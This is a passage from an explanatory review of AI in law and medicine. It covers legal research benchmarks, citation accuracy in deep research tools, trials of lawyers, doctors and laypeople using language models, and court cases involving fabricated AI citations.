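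The hardest recent test is Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which put 413 questions by practising lawyers to 13 general-purpose models released between February and June 2026. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Each question had nine requirements on average, and an answer passed only if it met all of them and its citations led to the authorities it named. The table shows five of the models.

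| Model | All requirements met, with search | All requirements met, without search | Partial credit, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 7.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.8% | 6.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% |

The weakest model with search beat the strongest model without it, but more searching did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 and passed only 15.5% of the questions.

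Full passes are less common than high partial scores partly because an answer must meet every requirement to pass. A model that met each of nine requirements 85% of the time, independently, would meet all nine only 23% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than that, so its misses must have clustered in certain questions. About 41% of all failures included a miss on one of the most heavily weighted requirements, such as the main legal conclusion. In 4.3% of attempts, the answer met every requirement and failed only because a link was invalid or led to the wrong authority.

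Results also varied by subject, from an average of 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. Questions that required the model to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict, had a pass rate of 20.4%, against 29.9% for the rest. GPT-5.4 marked the answers. In a check on 341 requirements, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, slightly more than the attorneys' own rate of agreement. No lawyers took the test, so the results don't show whether a lawyer would score higher or lower than 42.9%.

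Thomson Reuters had run its own model on this benchmark by August 2026, before Vals published the paper (*Thomson*, 2026). Two of the company's executives, Hron and Schwarz, report in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (2026) that the model was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 across a range of benchmarks. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes another Thomson Reuters evaluation, in which attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 tasks. The company designed that benchmark itself, so the results need outside confirmation.

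### Academic search and "deep research" tools

Academic tools use similar methods. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that searches a collection of scientific papers, drafts an answer with references, then criticises and revises the draft, searching again where needed. The team also used the system's drafts and final answers to train a small open model with 8 billion weights. Taking references from a fixed collection of real papers makes fabrication less likely, but a paper may still not support the sentence that cites it, and the self-criticism step can miss the model's misreadings.

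"Deep research" tools search more widely, planning a series of web searches and reading many pages before writing a long report with references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that existing tests of these tools check whether a source supports the claim, but not whether the cited web address exists. Studies of fabricated references often check whether a source exists, but not whether it supports the claim. The table includes the check of OpenEvidence's medical references by Lotan and colleagues, described earlier, and DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks.

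| Test | System | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.1, legal documents | 93.4% matched a real case | Not tested |
| Lotan and colleagues | OpenEvidence | No fabrication confirmed in 4,979 | Not tested |
| DeepResearch Bench | OpenAI Deep Research | Not tested | 78% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Claude with search | Not tested | 94% |

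*DeepTRACE* (2025) found lower figures in its audit of AI search engines and deep research tools, where between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate. No listed source supported 74.6% of the statements in reports from YouChat's deep research tool, or 97.5% of those in reports from Perplexity's. Many of the questions were on debatable subjects, which may be harder to source than plain facts.

A report can score well on citation accuracy and still contain many unsupported statements. Suppose a report makes ten statements and gives correct citations for four and no source for the other six. All of its citations are accurate, but 60% of its statements are unsupported. A long list of references can hide this, and *DeepTRACE* found that tools often listed sources they never cited in the text.

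A tool can find the right source but then drop or replace the citation. In many deep research tools, several "researcher" agents take notes and an "orchestrator" combines them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through such a system. In one example, a researcher's note cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders, but the orchestrator left out the citation when it paraphrased the note. In another, a note on how central banks invest their reserves cited a World Bank document, but the orchestrator cited a different one for the same information, so the link still led to a genuine World Bank report.

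*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that deep research tools should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it and show where sources disagree. With such links, a model could still misread a passage, but a reader could find the mistake without searching a 200-page document.

Models can also check citations, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked GPT-5, which had access to legal databases, to find them. It found 84.4% of the false citations, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer relying on it would have to look into many false alarms. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers.

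## Trials with lawyers, doctors and the public

People usually work faster with a language model, and in recent trials lawyers and doctors often did better work with one. But members of the public did not benefit from the models, even though the same models tested alone named a relevant condition in 95% of medical cases. Many doctors follow a model's advice when it is wrong, and neither training nor explanations reliably prevent this.

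### Why a model's score does not predict the user's

How well a person does with a model depends on how they respond to its answers as well as on how often it is right:

accuracy with help = *a* · *f* + (1 − *a*) · *d*

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *f* is how often the person reaches the right answer when the model is right, and *d* is how often they reach it when the model is wrong. Suppose *a* is 90%, *f* is 80% and *d* is 40%. The person is then right in 76% of cases. A model that is right 95% of the time raises this only to 78%. If the person instead learns to recognise good advice, so that *f* rises to 90%, they are right in 85% of cases with the original model.

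In a conversation, the person also affects *a*, because the model has only the facts they provide about their situation. A tenant who doesn't mention her overnight carer may never hear about the extra bedroom, even if the model can state the rule correctly.

To measure a tool's effect, researchers need a comparison group. If a hospital compared doctors who chose to use a model with doctors who didn't, the users might do better because they are younger, keener or less busy. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. But it doesn't make an artificial task realistic, and a trial covers only the outcome its designers chose. In medicine, that outcome may be a score for reasoning about written cases, a count of errors in real care, or what happened to the patients. An improvement in one may not lead to an improvement in another.

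### Law students with two kinds of tool

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the first randomised trial of a language model in law. GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools from 2024: the reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a specialist vLex product that combines retrieval with ready-made prompts. The 127 participants were law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each completed two tasks without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview (Needham, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 2025). The tasks included writing an email to a client, a legal memo and a contract, and analysing a complaint. The table gives the team's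 first results, released in March 2025, as reported in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, in the four tasks that improved | 8% to 15% better | 10% to 28% better |
| Time, in the five tasks that got faster | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 3 | 11 |

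Students without AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as those with Vincent. If everyone finished every task, students used each tool on 254 pieces of work, with about one hallucination per 85 pieces for Vincent and one per 23 for o1-preview. These rates are imprecise because they are based on so few hallucinations, and LawNext doesn't separate fabricated citations from other false statements.

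The tools mostly improved clarity, organisation and professional tone. Accuracy clearly improved only with o1-preview, on a task that dealt with a single document. Neither tool improved the only contract, a non-disclosure agreement. o1-preview improved the analysis more than Vincent did, deepening the students' reasoning in three tasks, but Vincent led to fewer false statements.

The reported productivity gains are larger, up to 115% for Vincent and 140% for o1-preview in the working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. If productivity means quality per hour, work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time is a gain of 78% (1.28/0.72 − 1). The higher figures may therefore partly reflect how the team averaged across students. The journal version gives a range of 50% to 130%. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) calls the productivity claim "empirically settled",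 which is too strong for one trial with students on set tasks.

### A court assistant that shows its evidence

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for reviewing requests for default judgments, which creditors can make when someone sued over a debt doesn't respond. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen requirements. The team audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether.

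The assistant runs on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. For each requirement, it retrieves pages from the case file and picks out the relevant quotations and tables. Software prevents invented quotations by checking that each quotation and table appears in the file before the model writes its recommendation. The user sees the recommendation with links to the evidence.

The 66 participants, all law students, had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students who used it were 25.9% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average. Averaging the published accuracy figures for each requirement gives about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together.

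Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly all the requirements were met, so a reviewer who approved everything would also have scored about 94%. According to counts derived from the paper's figures, students with the assistant caught about 75 of the 89 defects, while those without it caught about 67. False alarms fell from about 144 to 76, so most of the benefit came from rejecting fewer sound claims. The students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, which court staff don't have, so the effect in a real court could differ.

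### Practising patent lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and gave some of them a drafting assistant built for the trial. Attorneys who didn't know who had used AI scored the drafts, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Access to the tool raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would move a lawyer from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile.

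The gain didn't fade over the three months, which a one-day experiment could not have shown. But only 91 lawyers completed the trial, and if the tool influenced who dropped out, the groups were no longer fully comparable. Google funded the study and employed six of the seven researchers, and the firms already drafted patents for Google. The scores also measure overall quality, not how often a draft contained a serious mistake.

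### Doctors reasoning about written cases

The best-known medical trial found almost no benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 did not save the doctors a significant amount of time.

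GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial didn't measure why the doctors scored lower. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large gain but not a modest one.

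Later trials were more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five written cases, where several answers can be reasonable. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those with conventional resources, but took longer. As in the first trial, the study involved no real patients, and the score measured the doctors' reasoning.

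*From Tool to Teammate* tested whether a better procedure would help. The team instructed a version of GPT-4 to assess each case separately from the doctor, then set out where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. In this trial of 70 clinicians, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%. Doctors can gain a good deal from a model that is still better than they are on written cases. But the trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the procedure.

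### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study with real patients rather than written cases. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, carried it out with OpenAI. The study tested AI Consult, a tool that works in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. At set points, such as after the clinician enters a diagnosis, it sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green result means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one warns of a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at before continuing.

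This design avoids one possible problem in Goh's trial, because the clinician doesn't have to think of a question. But it risks showing clinicians so many warnings that they stop reading them, which is partly why Penda had reworked an earlier version.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent doctors reviewed the records of a sample. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Those figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error, so the reviewers must have counted many errors that would never have hurt anyone.

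About 3.8% of patients treated with the tool later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study would need to be far larger, or focus on serious illness, to detect an effect on health. The results are good evidence that a model can reduce mistakes in ordinary care, but they come from one clinic network with unusual experience of such tools, and the model's developer helped run the study.

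### Members of the public with a medical problem

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,298 laypeople in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a sudden, terrible headache on a night out with friends. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all general-purpose models from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine.

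| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts show that people often left out details the model needed. In 16 of 30 conversations the team examined closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, so missing information explains only part of the fall from 94.9%.

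The rest was lost between the model's reply and the person's final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, only about a third of the suggestions were right, and a layperson had little basis for choosing among them. Small changes in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help.

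Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, which is a reason to distrust product tests that use them, including the study of Doctorina described earlier. Simulated patients can describe symptoms clearly and tend to take the advice.

The participants were imagining an illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or ask more questions. Newer models may also do better by asking for missing facts before they answer. The trial did not test a specialist product, so it does not show whether a tool designed to interview patients would have prevented the failure.

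### When the advice is wrong

To measure automation bias, researchers have to show people advice that the researchers know is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this with 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had breathing failure. Their tool was an image model rather than a language model, and the team had deliberately biased some versions of it. One version always flagged pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

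Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. This could have exposed the bias, since the highlighted areas were sometimes irrelevant to the diagnosis. With explanations, the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The improvement of about two points could be due to chance.

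A trial in Pakistan found a similar effect with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only correct advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 28 points.

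All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge a model's output critically, but this did not fully protect them. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the loss would have been larger without the training.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures directly measure *f* and *d* in the formula above, and show that *d* can be very low even among specialists.

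*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice from AI also made participants less accurate than they were without it. The review reports that correct advice increased the probability of a right decision tenfold. That would be possible only if participants were right less than 10% of the time without help, so the figure is probably an odds ratio. According to the review, people also defer more to a model when its output is harder to check.

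This suggests that evidence a user can check quickly should work better than an account of the model's reasoning. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments that support this, and their own participants caught most of the assistant's mistakes using linked quotations. But for several requirements, students with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without it had judged correctly. Every student who had the assistant also had the quotations, so the trial doesn't show how much the quotations helped students catch mistakes.

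Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages in the original document cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

A model's written explanation can improve its users' average accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were about 12 points more accurate than those with no model, and also more accurate than those who saw only its answer. But an explanation can do this by making correct advice more convincing, without helping anyone spot a wrong answer. None of these trials compared people who were warned about errors with people who weren't, so they don't measure the effect of a warning.

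### Whether people lose the skill to check

Reviewers need to know a subject to catch a model's mistakes, and people might stop learning it if a model does the work. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial in which Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this risk with about 100 law students. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo summarising an unfamiliar area of law, while the other wrote it unaided. Both groups then worked without AI to answer questions and apply the law to a client's problem.

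The researchers had predicted that the students who used Gemini would understand less. Instead, they wrote better summaries, did no worse on the questions, and did better on the client's problem. One critic objected on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, 2026) that 75 minutes was too short for the unaided group to absorb the material. One of the researchers replied that the packet was only 12 pages long and that this group had used about 69 minutes on average.

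Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that students could consult their own summaries while working on the client's problem. The Gemini group had better summaries, so its higher marks may reflect better notes as well as better understanding. The questions, which students answered without notes, test learning more directly, but there were only six.

At the end of the trial, all participants used Gemini to revise their answer to the client's problem. Weak answers improved and strong ones often got worse. Some of this would happen without AI, because answers that score high partly by luck tend to score lower the next time. No group revised without Gemini, so we can't tell how much of the decline Gemini caused.

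To look for slower effects, Autor and colleagues had all the lawyers in the patent trial review a patent application without AI after 90 days. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool showed better judgment than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, but more of them scored high and more scored low. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence".

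The result for juniors is weak evidence because so few of them took the unaided test. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), puts the seniors' gain at 0.45 standard deviations and says that only 24 juniors took that test, seven of them in the control group. A simple comparison of 17 people with seven has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations (√(1/17 + 1/7)), as large as the seniors' gain, so the trial could easily have missed a similar gain or loss among juniors.

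The clearest sign of lost skill comes from AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced it. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Spotting growths on a video also differs greatly from drafting a memo, and no comparable result yet exists for doctors who use language models.

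### The trials compared

The effects below are on different scales, so their sizes cannot be compared directly.

| Trial | System | Users | Outcome | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Vincent AI; o1-preview | 127 law students | Quality and time | Better in 4 of 6 tasks, faster in 5 | Set tasks; few hallucinations to compare |
| Worledge and colleagues | Assistant using GPT-4.1 | 66 law students | Correct review of court files | +5.3 points; 25.9% faster | No group without citations |
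| Autor and colleagues | Custom drafting tool | 133 patent lawyers | Draft quality; later unaided review | +0.38 SD on drafts; unaided gain for seniors only | 42 did not finish; very few juniors |
| Bednar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 100 law students | Later unaided work | Better, not worse | Students could consult AI-assisted notes |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 doctors | Reasoning score | +2 points, not significant | Written cases |
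| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | GPT-4 | 92 doctors | Reasoning score | About +6.5 points | Written cases |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT-4 | 70 clinicians | Reasoning score | +7 to +10 points | No group with ordinary GPT-4 |
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | AI Consult (GPT-4o) | Clinicians at 15 clinics | Clinical errors; patients' reports | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors; no clear change for patients | One network; OpenAI took part |
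| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 1,298 members of the public | Condition and action chosen | No better than usual methods | Imagined illness |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Deliberately biased image models | 457 clinicians | Correct diagnosis | −11.3 points; −9.1 with explanations | Not a language model |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o with planted errors | 44 doctors | Reasoning score | −14 points | No untrained group |

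All the named language models date from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of December 2026 are right more often, which raises *a*, but people may still fail to give them the necessary facts or notice their remaining mistakes. People could even get worse at checking if they rarely see an error and stop looking for one.

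## Errors found in court filings, clinical use and published research

By late November 2026, one researcher had found 2,334 court cases involving false material from AI, mostly invented citations. Medicine has far fewer records of such errors, because errors in care are harder to notice and staff report few of them. In research, two audits found invalid or fabricated references in about 1% of papers at leading computer science conferences. These records show that false material gets past the people who should have checked it, but they don't measure how often this happens.

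### The database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. About a month later it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 17 May 2026 it held 1,455. The latest figure is 2,334, from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026).

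Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, it also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin does not try to track every fake citation, so the total is a count of cases, and one case can involve many errors. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. Other entries record only a warning from the judge.

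Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 (68%) came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries. Charlotin told Robert that US court information is easier to obtain, so the high US share does not necessarily mean that American lawyers are more careless.

People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the others involve expert witnesses, judges or prosecutors. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of its entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, and classes the rest as mixed or unclear. The entries include suspected and disputed cases. Lee, a barrister,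 warns that the percentages do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many documents each group writes with AI.

The count may now be growing more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mostly credits better models and tools for the slowdown, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". But some of the fall is probably because he finds some decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 were from the fourth quarter. If Charlotin sorts cases by the date of the decision, at least 33 of the new entries came from earlier periods, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise as he finds more.

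### How often a legal product was involved

Most entries don't identify the tool the lawyer used. Vaquill found that of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 321 list the tool only as "implied" and 145 as "unidentified". Another 117 name a tool. About 57 of these name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Lexis or Westlaw. Legal products appear in about 26% to 34% of the entries that name a tool and 5% to 7% of all entries involving lawyers.

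Some lawyers will not explain where false material in their filings came from. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) describes a brief that included two opinions and at least five quotations that did not exist. The Eleventh Circuit ordered the lawyer to account for them. He replied only that the material "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions". The judges suspected AI use but could not confirm it.

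A tool named in a case is not always proven to have caused the errors. In *Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the District of Connecticut attributed fabricated citations to Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool. The lawyer said he had used it to draft the brief, but Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* reports that the company disputes that its platform can draft documents. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over an unverified reply brief. She named two legal products among her sources, but according to Vaquill, the court did not determine which source had produced the errors.

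Buying a well-known legal product does not remove the risk. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a Pennsylvania case in which eight fake citations came from what the ruling called one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". The database cannot show whether these products are safer than ChatGPT, because ChatGPT would appear more often in it even if the error rates were the same. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work.

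### Three cases in which checking failed

A patent lawyer at a small firm used Strongsuit, an AI product for lawyers, to outline a reply brief, find helpful statements in a deposition and then write a first draft. The dispute was over claim construction, the stage at which a court decides what the words of a patent cover. Choe-Groves explains in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* that the lawyer jumped from section to section while editing and missed a one-page section. That section proposed a different meaning from the one his client had been arguing for. He did not read the whole brief before filing it.

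In August 2026 a Delaware federal judge decided not to punish a lawyer whose brief contradicted his client's position, because he had disclosed the error quickly and accepted responsibility. The lawyer found the mistake himself and told his opponents, and the two sides then told the court. His opponents had already answered the mistaken arguments, so they had to withdraw part of their own brief too. The lawyer said the brief relied on authentic law, and the judge distinguished the case from those with invented citations. Searching for each citation in a database would not have revealed the contradiction.

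On 8 June 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, sanctioned all four lawyers in a dispute over legal fees after both sides cited fake cases. The judge could not find six of the cases cited, four in the city's filings and two in the plaintiff's. On each side, a lead lawyer from another state wrote the filings, and a local lawyer admitted in Mississippi shared responsibility for them.

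The plaintiff's lead lawyer drafted her brief with First Drafts, an AI program for legal documents, and checked none of its citations. She told the court that she did not know what a hallucinated case was, and the judge did not believe her. Her local colleague discussed the substance of the drafts with her but never looked up the cases.

The city's lead lawyer had used research software built for her firm. It covered the places where the firm usually practised, and she first told the judge that these did not include Mississippi. When the judge expressed concern, she said the software was supposed to cover the region. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output, and she had attended courses that covered AI, but she did not check either filing. Her local colleague had let her add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read. He did not see these two before she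 filed them or read them when the court's automatic notice arrived.

The city's lawyer also argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this, calling it, in another court's words, a "stroke of pure luck". The judge fined the two lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in the district for two years. The judge also fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case. The clients lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers. In March 2026, two months after apologising at the hearing, the plaintiff's lead lawyer had filed two more documents with invented law in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

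In a Delaware federal case reported in November 2026, the court found authorities invented by AI in a brief from the previous year, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

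| Filing | Check by the drafter | Check by a second lawyer | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent brief, Delaware | Missed one section; no final reading | None described | The drafter |
| Plaintiff's brief, Mississippi | None | Discussed the argument, not the citations | The court |
| City's filings, Mississippi | None, despite the firm's policy | None; did not see them before filing | The court |
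| Brief reported in November 2026, Delaware | Did not catch the invented authorities | Received the brief at the last minute | The court |

A second lawyer's signature on a filing helps catch errors only if that lawyer checks the cited sources. Two lawyers who each independently catch nine in ten bad citations would together miss one in 100, but they would miss one in ten if the second signed without checking. In a patent case in February 2026, the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one party had violated the rules by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented authority.

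Corrections can fail too. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from December 2025, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up. The case also has the largest amount in the database for a US lawyer, about $110,000, compared with a median of $3,000. Both figures combine penalties and opponents' legal fees.

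### When the error is in the judge's order

A judge's order has legal force as soon as the court issues it, so an error in an order can do more damage than one in a brief. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in southern Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Wingate replaced the order after the state's lawyers pointed out the errors.

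In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to help draft the order. His office normally reviewed drafts several times and checked their citations, but this early draft went onto the public record before those checks. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for a decision that he also had to withdraw. That draft had also skipped his office's review process.

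Invented cases can also end up in a judge's order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that did not exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. The order would probably have stood if the wife had not appealed.

### Errors in medical care

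Courts are unusually good at exposing this kind of error because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes and judges publish their decisions. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, opponents identified invented citations five days after the brief was filed. Errors in a doctor's notes are harder to find because the notes are confidential and no opponent reads them.

Medical incident databases were not designed for chatbots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT are not usually regulated as devices, so a doctor who gets bad advice from one may have no obvious reason to report it there. The FDA warns that its reports cannot establish how often a problem occurs, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often people used each device. The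 AI Incident Database, a public collection covering all uses of AI, relies largely on news reports, which favour dramatic cases.

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. In one test, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode over a patient's shoulder blade during electrosurgery, which could cause burns. The ranking reflects ECRI's tests and expert judgement and does not measure how often harm occurs.

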